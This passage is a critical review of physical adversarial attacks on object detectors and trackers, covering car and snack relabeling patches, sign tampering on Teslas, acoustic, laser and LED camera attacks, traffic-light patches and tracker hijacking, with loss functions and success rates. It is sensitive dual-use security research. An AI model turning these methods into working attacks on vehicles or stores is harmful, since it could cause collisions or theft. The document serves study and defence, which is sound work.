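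These tests show that the pattern still works after being printed and filmed with an ordinary printer and camera, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work on roads. The two clips contain about 160 frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 95.9% is closer to a result for two approaches than for 160 independent trials. The tests also used a sheet of paper on a toy, which avoids the glare of a full-size hood in sunlight, rain, dirt and the compressed video of a distant traffic camera.

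Filming a toy by itself also leaves out the lanes and other vehicles that give a detector some evidence of size on a street, which could help distinguish a car from a much larger bus. The digital test used real streets but a pasted patch, so neither experiment combined a printed patch with a real road.

The group published a short demonstration video of a real car, which shows that the attack can work on one car in one setting. The paper does not report the success rate, number of attempts or distances for this test, and a demonstration is likely to show an attempt that worked. The group also did not connect the detector to a traffic-light controller, so the experiments do not show that the driver would get a green light.

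### The claim to be first

Shapira and colleagues describe their attack as the first targeted misclassification attack on a detector with the patch on the target object. This claim is narrow, because their own comparison table lists ShapeShifter as a misclassification attack on a detector with physical tests. The table separates the two attacks because Chen and colleagues printed a new stop sign instead of adding a patch to an existing object. A patch is more convenient, but a full-size print can also cover an existing sign. ShapeShifter's "person" sign had made a detector give a real object a chosen label four years earlier.

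The table omits the camouflage attack of Huang and colleagues, which was universal and physical, and aimed at a chosen label when the target was a person. They used several patterns on one body and did not measure how often the detector gave the chosen label. Shapira and colleagues added a single patch for any car, a moving target and a measured rate for the chosen label. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, also from 2022, also found fewer targeted attacks on detectors than untargeted ones.

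### Snacks and fruit in an unmanned store

A car patch has to handle only one original class, whereas an attacker in a shop might want any of many products to pass for a particular cheaper one. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of label change, alongside hiding and creation attacks, in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*. Unstaffed stores increasingly rely on ordinary colour cameras because depth cameras and weight sensors are expensive.

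The group trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on 21 kinds of snacks and, separately, on 10 kinds of fruit. They computed patches for each target class and placed them at random positions on the products. For a target class t, the main part of the relabeling loss is

max(s_c, c ≠ t) + 2 · (1 − s_t).

The first term lowers the score of the strongest competing class, and the second raises the target's score. The second has double weight because the target's score starts near zero and is hard to raise, which is close to the reason Shapira and colleagues favored "bus". The loss leaves objectness alone so that the detector still outputs the box.

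Na and colleagues also noticed that successful patches tend to take on the target product's colours. They added a term that compares the patch's colour histogram with that of the product, which an attacker can photograph on the shelf. The gain was small, from 16.5% to at most 18.0% in the relabeling test on snacks. A patch in the target's colours may also work by substitution, where the detector finds a small false product on top of a real one, as with ShapeShifter's "sports ball".

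They count an attack as successful only if the original product disappears from the list and the target appears, which excludes double detections. A second measure compares the false box with the original one, using a form of IoU that also penalizes a displaced centre and different proportions. They added it because an anomaly detector could easily catch a label on a very small box. The table gives digital results for patches that started from plain gray, with success rates in percent.

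| Detector and products | Hiding | Creation | Relabeling | Box score for relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, snacks | 91.1 | 34.7 | 17.6 | 0.255 |
| Faster R-CNN, snacks | 73.7 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 0.160 |
| YOLOv5, fruit | 95.1 | 44.6 | 23.4 | 0.154 |
| Faster R-CNN, fruit | 92.2 | 47.3 | 2.1 | 0.041 |

Relabeling was the hardest in every row, and on Faster R-CNN with fruit it failed completely, doing no better than random noise, which scored 2.4%. Hiding was easier partly because the patch covers some of the product. Patches of random noise hid 66% of the snacks and 70% of the fruit from Faster R-CNN, so on snacks the computed patch added only eight points. Covering the product doesn't help relabeling in the same way, because random noise almost never produces a chosen label.

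The box scores are low but hard to interpret, because the paper does not explain how failed attempts count toward the average. In some of its photographs, though, a patch smaller than the product changed the label while the box kept its full size, which looks like strict relabeling.

For the physical test, the group put snacks and realistic models of fruit on a shelf under a webcam and attached printed patches. They tried five original products and, for creation and relabeling, five target classes, with 150 consecutive frames for each combination. Hiding succeeded in 69.1% of frames for snacks and 77.6% for fruit, creation in 24.0% and 44.6%, and relabeling in 10.1% and 10.2%. With a patch of random noise, the detector missed or mislabeled one snack in only four of 150 frames and one fruit in only two, so covering the product does not explain these hiding results.

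The average was 10%, but results varied widely between classes. In the digital tests, the best target reached 52.6% for snacks and 59.3% for fruit, and both detectors tended to be vulnerable to the same targets. An attacker could choose one of these if any cheaper product would do, but may have no chance if the label must be a particular product. Many patches that failed to relabel a product still stopped the detector from reporting the original one, which might be enough for a thief. ShapeShifter's signs often had the same effect when seen from a moving car.

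The gap between 10% here and 95.9% on the toy cars may overstate how much harder products are to relabel than cars, because the tests differed. Shapira and colleagues changed one class into a similar one, placed the patch carefully and did not exclude double detections, whereas Na and colleagues averaged over many pairs of products and excluded them. No one has run both attacks under the same rules, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

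### Attacking the store without its model

An attacker is unlikely to have the store's detector, so Na and colleagues first computed patches on Faster R-CNN and tried them on YOLOv5. Relabeling succeeded in about 0.5% of cases for snacks and 1.3% for fruit. The three most vulnerable target classes reached only 1.3% for snacks and 3.0% for fruit. Hiding still worked in roughly half of cases, although random noise accounted for 34% with snacks and 39% with fruit.

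They then assumed that the attacker could query the detector repeatedly and train a substitute, called a shadow model, on its outputs. Patches computed on the shadow model relabeled about 5% of the snacks and 10% of the fruit. For the three best targets, the rates were 13.6% for snacks and 25.6% for fruit. These rates are much higher than with plain transfer, and the rate for fruit is almost half the rate with full access.

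The test favored the attacker, however, because the shadow model was a larger version of YOLOv5, the same design as the store's detector, and the attacker had images of the same products from the same dataset. Both black-box tests were also digital. The study did not include a payment system, so it does not show how many wrong frames would change a bill. Na and colleagues argue that even occasional errors would take up staff time and reduce customers' trust, which is plausible but untested.

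### Transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

All the relabeling rates above come from SSD, Faster R-CNN or the YOLO series up to YOLOv5. Many newer detectors based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, learn to give one prediction per object and don't use NMS. A patch would then have fewer overlapping candidates to change, and Shapira and colleagues' method of selecting candidates would have to be adapted. Open-vocabulary detectors, which are also newer, take their list of classes as text when they run. A patch could make such a detector report a bus only if the operator had listed buses or something the detector confuses with them.

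These are reasons to expect different results, but they aren't evidence that relabeling is easier or harder. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a transformer-based detector, YOLOS, but tests hiding rather than relabeling. The attack uses only the detector's scores and searches for the patch's position, texture and size together, enlarging the patch when progress stalls. It hid objects effectively from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and somewhat less effectively from YOLOS. In the store study, patches that hid about half the products from an unfamiliar detector relabeled almost none, so the YOLOS result is a poor guide to whether an attacker could choose the labels YOLOS assigns.

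## Traffic lights and road signs given another meaning, 2020 to 2026

The label a detector gives a traffic light or speed limit sign is almost an instruction to the car. A light has the same position and size whether it is red or green, so only its class indicates whether a car should stop or go. By contrast, when a detector mislabels a car as a bus, or a snack as a cheaper one, other software still has to decide how to respond.

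An attacker who wants a car to drive through a red light has to make its detector label the light green, because hiding the light doesn't have the same effect. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a car that finds no light at a junction should slow down or stop, and may notice from its map that one is missing.

Most of the detectors in the earlier experiments could not misread a light's colour, because COCO puts all traffic lights in one class. Systems built for driving read the colour in one of two ways. Some detect red and green lights as separate classes in one step. Others, including Apollo, first find the light and then pass that part of the image to a separate colour classifier. Against the second design, an attacker can change the reported colour without changing the box, as long as the first step still finds the light.

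### Tape on a speed limit sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. It reports that printed signs, computed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the system in real driving. The security company McAfee followed with a better-known test that also looked at how the car reacted. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that began with a webcam and the team's own sign classifier. Stickers made this classifier read a stop sign as an "added lane" sign and a 35 mph limit as 45.

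The team then tried stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had Mobileye cameras with the EyeQ3 chip, part of Tesla's hardware pack 1. The cars read the 35 mph sign as 85 mph. In the laboratory the sign had been misread as 45 mph, so the attack transferred to the cars, but apparently not with the label the team had chosen.

The researchers used fewer and fewer stickers to find out when the effect would stop. The camera still read 85 when they had replaced the original four stickers with one strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

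These cars had a feature that let the driver set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by double-tapping a lever. When the driver did this after passing the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. McAfee says the researchers braked well before the car reached that speed, so the test did not show the full increase described in MIT Technology Review's headline, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. The attack also seemed to work only when the driver first engaged the cruise control, so it depended on the driver accepting the wrong limit at that moment.

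McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in autumn 2019. Both expressed interest, but neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such cases, and McAfee did not reproduce the error in a very limited test of a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016 and, according to Fortune (2020), did not respond to requests for comment. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Mobileye told the press that a person could have misread the sign too and that the camera was not designed specifically for fully autonomous driving.

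Mobileye's first point is somewhat persuasive. Extending the middle bar of a 3 makes it look more like an 8, so the tape is closer to a small forgery than to a computed pattern that only a network would misread. But McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realize anyone had altered it, which suggests that they still read it as 35. Nobody measured how often drivers would misread it. The output is fairly clear evidence of relabeling, since the car kept reporting a speed limit sign and changed only the number. This evidence comes from a camera that was already several years old in 2020.

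### Production cars from 2023 and 2024

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, tested production cars much more broadly, but only against hiding attacks. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from a different popular brand. Two cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs. One car recognized both, so there were five pairs of car and sign type.

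The group reproduced three published attacks: the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, the one by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack that had worked on one unnamed commercial vehicle. They computed each attack on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each pair of car and sign, or 30 combinations in all. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. Every car displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

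Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any drive. The other two, Eykholt and colleagues' attack computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. So a published attack can work reliably on a recent production car, but an attacker without a test car would have little idea which attack works on which car model.

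The study contains one indirect result about relabeling. It counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the correct sign, so reading a 25 mph limit as another number should have counted. No car made that mistake in 54 drives past altered speed limit signs. The patterns were meant to hide the sign, so this is weak evidence about relabeling, but an odd pattern on the sign was not enough by itself to make these cars misread the number.

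The group estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, while the group tested only one model from each of four of them.

The low success rate may partly come from the sign memory mentioned earlier. The group showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To estimate the effect on attacks, they divided the approach to a sign into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize what it detects. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x, then

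hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ, and creation with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

For x = 0.5 and m = 5, the formulas give 3% and 97%. These figures are rough, because the formulas treat the stretches as independent. In the group's own outdoor measurements, Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid a stop sign from the model used to compute the attack in 56.8% of frames. With a version of the formula that allows the success rate to vary with distance, this figure fell to 6.6%.

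A relabeling attack might need only one stretch where it works for the car to memorize the false label, but the car could also memorize the true label from any stretch where the attack fails. The outcome depends on which reading the car keeps. If the latest reading replaces earlier ones, the attack has to work only at close range, where a strip of tape on a digit is easiest to see. The group did not test conflicting readings.

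### Changing the picture inside the camera

An attacker can also interfere with the camera instead of the sign or light. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) did this with sound. Many cameras have a stabilizer that measures the camera's movement with small inertial sensors and compensates for it. Sound at these sensors' resonant frequency can produce a false movement signal, so the stabilizer corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture.

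Different blurs cause different errors, so the group searched for useful ones by querying the detector, without access to its weights. For what they call an altering attack, they looked for a blur that maximizes

w₁ · IoU(b, b′) · C · s − w₂ · ‖Δ‖,

where b is the object's box in the clean image, b′ is the box after the attack, C is the confidence of b′, s is its score for the target class, and Δ is the strength of the manipulation, with weights w₁ and w₂. The IoU factor favors a wrong label in the object's original place. For creation, they divided by the overlap with existing boxes instead, to make sure that the new object was not a converted old one. Few attack papers write the difference between relabeling and creation into the objective like this.

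The table gives simulated success rates in percent on 200 images from Berkeley Deep Drive.

| Detector | Hiding | Creating a chosen class | Altering to a chosen class | Altering to any other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 91.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 100 | 34.3 | 32.3 | 98.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 | 37.7 | 34.1 | 99.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 98.0 |
| Apollo's detector | 100 | 40.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 |

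Blur nearly always removed the right label, but it gave the attacker little control over the new one, probably because one blur covers the whole picture and has only a few adjustable directions and strengths, whereas a patch has thousands of adjustable pixels. Success also varied widely between pairs of classes. On YOLOv3, blur could change the label to "car" for every bus and for 78% of the traffic lights. The paper's headline rate of 95.1% for altering is for a looser goal, in which the label of an object that matters for driving changes to that of any object that does not, or the reverse.

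In a test with a phone camera on a moving vehicle, attacks that hid an object succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 43.7% for attacks that created a nonexistent object and 43.1% for attacks that altered a real one.

Yan and colleagues used a laser to change the colour a car reads from a traffic light. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. A laser pulse that reaches the lens while only some rows are exposed leaves a coloured stripe across those rows. The stripe has to tint the traffic light enough to change the colour the car reads, but the detector must still recognize it as a traffic light. In tests with YOLOv4, wide stripes greatly reduced the detector's confidence, so the group used narrow ones.

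The researchers tested the attack on two open-source recognition systems and five cameras, including one used in Tesla vehicles. The highest average success rate was 86.25% for making a green light look red, but only 30% for the more dangerous change, making a red light look green. The attack also worked in consecutive frames from a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away, and consecutive errors matter more for a car's decision than isolated ones.

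The attacker has to keep the beam on a moving camera and match the timing of its shutter. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) avoids the aiming problem by lighting the sign with a flickering LED, which produces stripes on the sign in the camera's picture. The flicker still has to match the shutter's timing, or the stripes roll across the sign and the label changes over time.

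*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combines a printed patch with sound. The patch takes effect only when sound blurs the camera's picture in a particular way, so it is harmless to most passing cars. It was trained to cause the wrong output with the blur and leave the output correct without it, with a separate loss for each goal. An attack counted as successful only if it met both goals.

In simulation, the success rates were 88.4% for hiding and 91.9% for creating, both on three object detectors, and 85.7% for altering, on eight image classifiers. Classifiers don't output boxes, so the altering attack did not have to keep a box in place. Its results also depended heavily on the target label. On one classifier, the patch produced "traffic light" over 99% of the time and "trolleybus" 0.04% of the time.

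In tests with a real vehicle, against the detector the patch was computed on, hiding succeeded in 100% of the best 150 consecutive frames and creating in 86.4%. The group did not test altering on the road. *TPatch* is therefore good evidence that sound can switch a patch on, but not that such a patch can change the label a detector gives an object.

### A patch under the light

Until 2025, most physical attacks on traffic lights used light beams or infrared lamps. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues used a printed patch, to their knowledge the first against a traffic light detector. They placed it directly beneath the light, like a poster on the pole, because an attacker can't reach or cover a traffic light as easily as they can put stickers on a road sign.

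The paper assumes full access to the detector and trains a universal patch for strict relabeling. It excludes hiding, because a car with a stored map of traffic lights could compensate for it, and creation, because it produces implausible detections. The paper names green-to-red as its main focus, probably by mistake, since most of the experiments it describes are red-to-green.

The loss has four terms:

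L = α·L_cls + β·L_bbox + γ·L_tv + δ·L_green.

L_cls is the detector's classification loss for the wrong colour, and L_bbox penalizes a box that departs from the light's true box. L_tv is the smoothing term used for other patches. L_green blurs the patch's green channel and penalizes the amount of green that remains. Without this penalty, the patch might develop a green spot that the detector reports as a separate light. The training software resizes the patch to two to three times the width of each light's box, pastes it underneath and updates it in ten steps before moving on to the next light.

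The group first pasted patches into the test images of four public datasets and ran versions of YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 trained on each.

| Dataset | Classes | Test images | Average box in pixels | Lights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 4 | 8,334 | 11 × 23 | 1.85 |
| LISA | 7 | 3,348 | 35 × 56 | 2.96 |
| HDTLR | 16 | 1,098 | 20 × 55 | 2.15 |
| DTLD | 20 | 12,453 | 16 × 51 | 7.02 |

Here the classification and smoothing terms were enough to change labels stably. BSTLD was the easiest to attack, which the group attributes to its small number of classes. On LISA and HDTLR, the detectors missed some lights instead of mislabeling them, and reported lights on the patch itself. In images with several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. A patch meant to turn red arrows into green ones also made the detector confuse different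 kinds of green arrow, probably because the arrows look similar.

The paper calls these results strong but gives no success rates, so they cannot be compared with the rates for buses or snacks. The patches were also larger than the lights. A square patch two to three times as wide as the box covers roughly two to four times the area of an average BSTLD light.

### Red disappears, but green does not appear

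For the first printed test, Pavlitska and colleagues used a portable traffic light of the kind used for single-lane traffic at roadworks. They labeled 388 photographs of it and chose a YOLOv7 model that recognized it almost perfectly without a patch. They took the test pictures from 2 to 10 metres away. The detector found the light reliably only from more than 6 metres, because closer lights looked larger than those in its training data. A patch 45 centimetres wide failed to suppress the red label as the distance increased. Patches of 60 and 75 centimetres did about equally well.

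In digital images, a patch trained with the box term L_bbox made the detector report a green light in the right place. When the group printed the patch and put it under the real light, the detector stopped reporting red but did not report green either, so the attack hid the light instead of changing its label.

To find out why, the group used GradCAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a chosen class score. A region at the top of the patch trained without the box term contributed strongly to "green", but the patch trained with the term had no such region. The group concluded that the term stops the patch from creating detections but does not affect how it suppresses red.

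This points to substitution rather than strict relabeling. If the patch changed the class of the light's own candidate, the box term should do little harm to the attack, because that candidate's box is already in the right place. But the green detection disappeared together with the green region on the patch. Most likely, the first patch suppressed the red light and, separately, its upper edge, just below the real lamp, looked like a green light.

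Two other observations fit this explanation. Penalizing green shrank the green spots on the patch and led to fewer detections of nonexistent lights. The patches the group later trained for the vehicle test also looked more like traffic lights than those trained only on the datasets.

The evidence is still limited. The group judged success by eye from photographs, and a saliency map shows where a score comes from but not which candidate survives NMS. Printing may also have weakened the green effect for some other reason, such as a shift in colour. Because the box term did work in digital images, strict relabeling may be possible there but fail when printed. The candidates before NMS would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

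### A research vehicle at a red light

The last test used a research vehicle based on an Audi Q5, which drove itself in a closed test area at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Its traffic light software, ATLAS, runs detectors on two camera streams and combines their output over time with a detailed map before classifying a light as red or green. The group trained patches against the vehicle's YOLOv8 model on images of three of the test area's lights, which gave them a considerable advantage over an attacker who has never seen the junction or the model.

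The box term and the penalty on green led to no successful attacks here, and the patches that worked apparently relied on the other two terms. ATLAS discards lights detected in implausible places, but it tolerates small differences between a detected box and the light's position on the map. A green detection at the top of a patch might be close enough to pass as the real light. If so, substitution could fool the car even though ATLAS rejects false lights elsewhere. The group doesn't test this explanation, but it fits both the tolerance and the saliency maps.

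The attack often failed. At junctions where two or more lights applied to the car, a patch under one of them did not affect the decision, because the unaffected light overrode it. The patch sometimes changed the label under an overcast sky, but under a bright, clear sky it only lowered the detector's confidence slightly. The largest of the three patch sizes tested, 80 centimetres square, worked best.

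When the flip did succeed, the car's behaviour changed as it approached:

- At what the paper calls "medium distances", the car read the red light as green and kept its speed without slowing down.
- Below 7 metres, it sometimes recovered the correct colour and then lost it again, so it alternated between holding its speed and braking as hard as it could.
- Below 2 metres, it always recognized red, but too late, and came to a halt past the stop line and inside the junction.

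The last two stages are dangerous in a way that a count of wrong frames would not show. For illustration, a car at 20 km/h travels from 7 metres to 2 metres in just under a second. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared from the 2-metre mark, it would need 2.2 metres to stop, even with an instant reaction, so the correct label in the final frames would come too late to keep it behind the line.

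The distances in the paper conflict, however. The set-up gives a range of 1 to 7 metres from the light, but the results describe reliable flips at medium distances and then a change below 7 metres. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the flips must have happened more than 7 metres away, outside the stated range. The paper also calls the flips reliable at medium distances but inconsistent in overcast weather, the only weather in which it reports any. A reader can't tell how far the car was from the light when it first made the mistake, or how much time it would have had to correct it.

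The paper shows that a printed patch can make a self-driving research car treat a red light as green, and describes the conditions that helped. It does not report success rates for any of the real-world tests, how many approaches the vehicle made, at what speeds, or whether the attack worked in most of the overcast approaches or only a few.

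## Moving the box in physical tests, 2022 to 2026

Jia and colleagues hijacked trackers by editing recorded video. On a road, an attacker has to move an object's reported position in a chosen direction by placing light or a pattern in front of a real camera. One group did this in 2022 with a projector, against trackers that follow a single object. Another group put patches on the back of a car to attack the multi-object trackers that driving systems use.

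### Projected noise and a single tracked object

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, an attack on Siamese trackers, which follow one object by its appearance. In each new frame, a neural network compares a stored picture of the object with the area around its last known position. The network classifies each part of that area as "target" or "background" and fits a box to the target. The tracker searches around that box in the next frame, so an error can carry over from frame to frame.

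The attacker uses a 3D scan of the scene to find surfaces that can show projected light, such as the road, buildings and other vehicles, and excludes the sky and glass. The noise for these surfaces comes from signed gradient steps that increase

L = Σ [ L_c(p_c) − L_c(p_c*) + λ · (L_r(p_r) − L_r(p_r*)) ],

where L_c is the tracker's classification loss, L_r is its box loss and λ is a weight. The correct labels and box are p_c and p_r. In p_c*, target and background change places, and p_r* is the box the attacker wants. Increasing L makes the correct answer fit worse and the attacker's answer fit better. The group also discarded any noise pattern whose effect a Kalman filter would largely undo.

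In the physical tests, a portable projector cast noise onto the surroundings of a car or pedestrian, and the trackers ran on video of the scene. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average when the noise was computed in advance for a known route, and 80.8% of the time when it was computed during the drive, at about 2.5 patterns per second. Most attacks needed 10 to 100 frames, or 0.3 to 3 seconds.

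The number of trials was small. The paper reports nine precomputed attacks for each of the three trackers used to generate noise, and between 5 and 11 attacks computed during the drive. Two of the success rates for precomputed attacks, 71.4% and 85.7%, correspond to five and six successes out of seven, so one set apparently had fewer than nine usable attacks. In successful tests, the noise covered about 62% of the camera's picture on average. The group did its street tests at night on residential roads with little traffic, and a daylight attack would require a much more powerful projector. A LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light, still detected the car in its original place after the attack moved the tracker's box.

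### Why the projector attack does not carry over

Most driving systems use multi-object trackers like those Jia and colleagues attacked, in which a detector finds every object and the tracker only links the boxes. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why AttrackZone does not extend to these trackers. First, they have no target and background labels for an attacker to swap. Second, the steps that match boxes and start or delete records provide no gradient. Third, the false box has to stay within the tracker's IoU limit from one frame to the next, whereas a Siamese tracker has no strict limit. Fourth, the false box only has to score highest in a Siamese tracker, but in a multi-object tracker the attacker also has to push the original box below the detector's threshold, or the tracker can keep matching it.

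The last difference is probably the most important in practice. AttrackZone's loss doesn't target a detector, so a detector might still locate the car correctly, and a tracker that relies on those detections would follow the car.

Muller and colleagues argue that their attack would work on several objects at once if a system ran a separate Siamese tracker for each, but they left testing this to future work. The four reasons don't rule it out, but they do mean that an attacker can't simply reuse AttrackZone against a system like Baidu Apollo.

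### Placing the patch and choosing the false box

Ma and colleagues designed ControlLoc for these multi-object trackers. It has the same two goals as the attack by Jia and colleagues: move-in, to make the victim brake for a parked car, and move-out, to make it drive into the car ahead. The attacker needs to know the detector's architecture and weights, and the IoU threshold the tracker uses to match boxes.

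The method first looks for the best place for the patch. It lays a mask M over the back of the car, with values between 0 and 1, and optimizes the mask together with a perturbation p. The altered image is

x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M,

so the perturbation replaces the original image x where M is close to 1. A window the size of the patch then slides over the mask, and the patch goes where the average value is highest. An extra loss term is supposed to gather the high values in one block. As printed, the term is the difference between the highest window average and the overall average, and minimizing it would spread the mask evenly, so the formula probably has the wrong sign.

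This search takes only 20 steps. With 1,000 steps to compute each patch, the attack succeeded 85% of the time when the patch was in the chosen place and 20% of the time when it was in a random place on the back of the car. In an earlier version of *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed that the search tended to put the patch on the side opposite to the box's intended direction of movement. This is surprising because Jia and colleagues had required the false box to overlap the patch, assuming that a patch most easily influences a detector's output near the patch.

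As in the attack by Jia and colleagues, the false box is the car's true box moved in the attack direction about as far as the tracker's matching threshold allows. ControlLoc calculates this limit using only the false box's IoU with the true box, not the tracker's Kalman filter, so one patch can work against several trackers with similar thresholds.

The attack must then find which of the detector's many candidates could become that box. The targeted detectors divide the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes for objects centred near it. Ma and colleagues take the cell that contains the centre of the desired box and, if it has several anchors, choose the anchor with the highest IoU with that box. If the detector has no anchors, they choose a cell a little further in the attack direction. They separately select the candidates to suppress, using the cell that belongs to the car's true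 box or, in detectors without anchors, the candidates' confidence and overlap.

This separation avoids the conflict between Jia and colleagues' two losses, which, as printed, apply to the same candidates. If a box 100 pixels wide moves by 33 pixels and the cells are 32 pixels wide, the original and shifted centres lie in different cells, so the attack can raise one candidate's score while lowering the scores of others.

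### Two losses in alternation

ControlLoc uses a score loss to decide which boxes appear and a regression loss to decide where the false box goes. Let F be the candidates to promote, E the candidates to suppress, and C a candidate's objectness multiplied by its highest class score. The score loss is

L_s = mean over E of [ C², if C is above the threshold ] + μ · mean over F of (1 − C)².

For a candidate with box b and a desired box b_t, the regression loss is

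L_r = mean over F of [ −log IoU(b, b_t) ] + β · mean over F of ‖centre(b) − centre(b_t)‖².

The weights μ and β balance the terms. The score loss uses the highest class score, whichever class it belongs to, so the false box does not have to be labeled "car". In practice, a box that largely overlaps a car will probably keep that label.

Ma and colleagues tried minimizing a weighted sum, L_r + η · L_s, with η at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the three lower values, the score of the false box barely rose. At 1,000, the score rose, but the box did not move to the right place and the tracker would not have matched it.

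The cause is the false box's low initial score, which produces a weak gradient. If C is the output of a single sigmoid, the function that turns a network's raw output into a number between 0 and 1, then the gradient of (1 − C)² with respect to the raw output has size 2C(1 − C)². This is 0.02 when C is 0.01 and 0.30 when C is one third, so the gradient is about 15 times smaller at the lower score, which has further to rise. The regression loss can have a large gradient and determine most of each step. A very large η reverses this imbalance for the whole optimization, even after the false box's score is high enough.

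ControlLoc therefore alternates between the two losses, as Ma, Wang and colleagues did in their 2023 work-in-progress attack. Each step reduces L_r if the false box survives NMS and none of the boxes the attack is trying to suppress do, and reduces L_s otherwise. The smoothing term applies at every step. The false box only needs a score high enough to survive NMS, so the attack doesn't use any of the patch's limited influence to raise the score further.

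The evidence for alternation is a set of loss curves in which all the losses fall together under the new rule but not under the weighted sums. The paper does not report how often the complete attack would succeed with a weighted sum, though its ablation of patch placement does measure success rates.

### Digital results and the comparison with Jia and colleagues

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOX and a model from Apollo), each with four trackers (Apollo's own, BoT-SORT, ByteTrack and StrongSORT). They used 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive and 20 from KITTI, another driving dataset, and tested each goal on half the clips from each dataset. The patches covered 12% of the target car on average.

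The attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases. The full table implies 12 failures among 640 combinations of clip, detector and tracker, and 8 of the 12 involve YOLOX, the only detector without anchors. Successful attacks needed 2.8 frames on average. Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, with a success rate of 96.9% and an average of 3.2 frames.

As in the study by Jia and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the tracker has lost the car once the attack ends, but here the detector has to produce the false boxes from an image containing the patch. The group computed the patches against the detectors alone and reused them for all four trackers, so the evidence is closer to 160 separate attacks than to 640. A patch that fools the detector will often hijack all four trackers, because they share a design in which a record takes H frames to start and R frames to delete. The group surveyed the 15 leading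 trackers with public code on one benchmark and found that 87% had this design.

The group also reproduced the patch method of Jia and colleagues, which succeeded 20.69% of the time overall. Its success rate was 24.8% on the three anchor-based detectors and 8.3% on YOLOX, compared with 99.4% and 90% for ControlLoc. The car disappeared when the weight on the false box was low. When the weight was high, the detector still found the car or reported several boxes.

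It is not clear which part of ControlLoc accounts for the improvement. With a randomly placed patch, ControlLoc succeeded only 20% of the time, about as often as the reproduced method. The paper lists random placement among the weaknesses of earlier attacks but does not say where the reproduced method's patches were placed. If they were placed randomly, better placement might explain much of the difference, although the two tests used different settings.

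### A monitor on the back of a car

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues put a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and inserted four altered frames into an ordinary advertisement video. One frame moves the car's box, and the other three hide the car while the tracker's record drifts away. They drove towards the car at a constant speed, filmed it with a camera configured like Apollo's, and analysed the footage with Apollo's detector and tracker.

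The tests covered four paths, about one metre apart sideways, under three lighting conditions and against six backgrounds, with five clips for each of the 72 combinations. The attack succeeded in 79% of the 360 clips. The table adds up the published results over the six backgrounds, so each entry is out of 30 clips.

| Path and goal | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1, move-out | 18 | 21 | 16 |
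| Path 2, move-out | 27 | 24 | 21 |
| Path 3, move-in | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| Path 4, move-in | 23 | 30 | 24 |

Path 1 had the lowest success rate, 61%. It appears to run most directly behind the target car, where a move-out attack could cause a rear-end collision. The attack worked better in cloudy weather, which the group attributes to the monitor looking dim in sunlight and producing glare at night. The method of Jia and colleagues failed in every clip, even though the group used the weight that had worked best in digital tests and simulated the same variation in viewing conditions.

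These results show that a displayed patch can hijack a tracker through a real camera, but not how the attack would work between two cars in traffic. The paper doesn't give the speed of the approaching vehicle, and its description suggests the target car was parked. A moving target would add vibration and changing reflections. The attacker would also have to show the four frames while the victim is within range, and would need the victim's exact detector, because the group did not test transfer to detectors not used to compute the patch.

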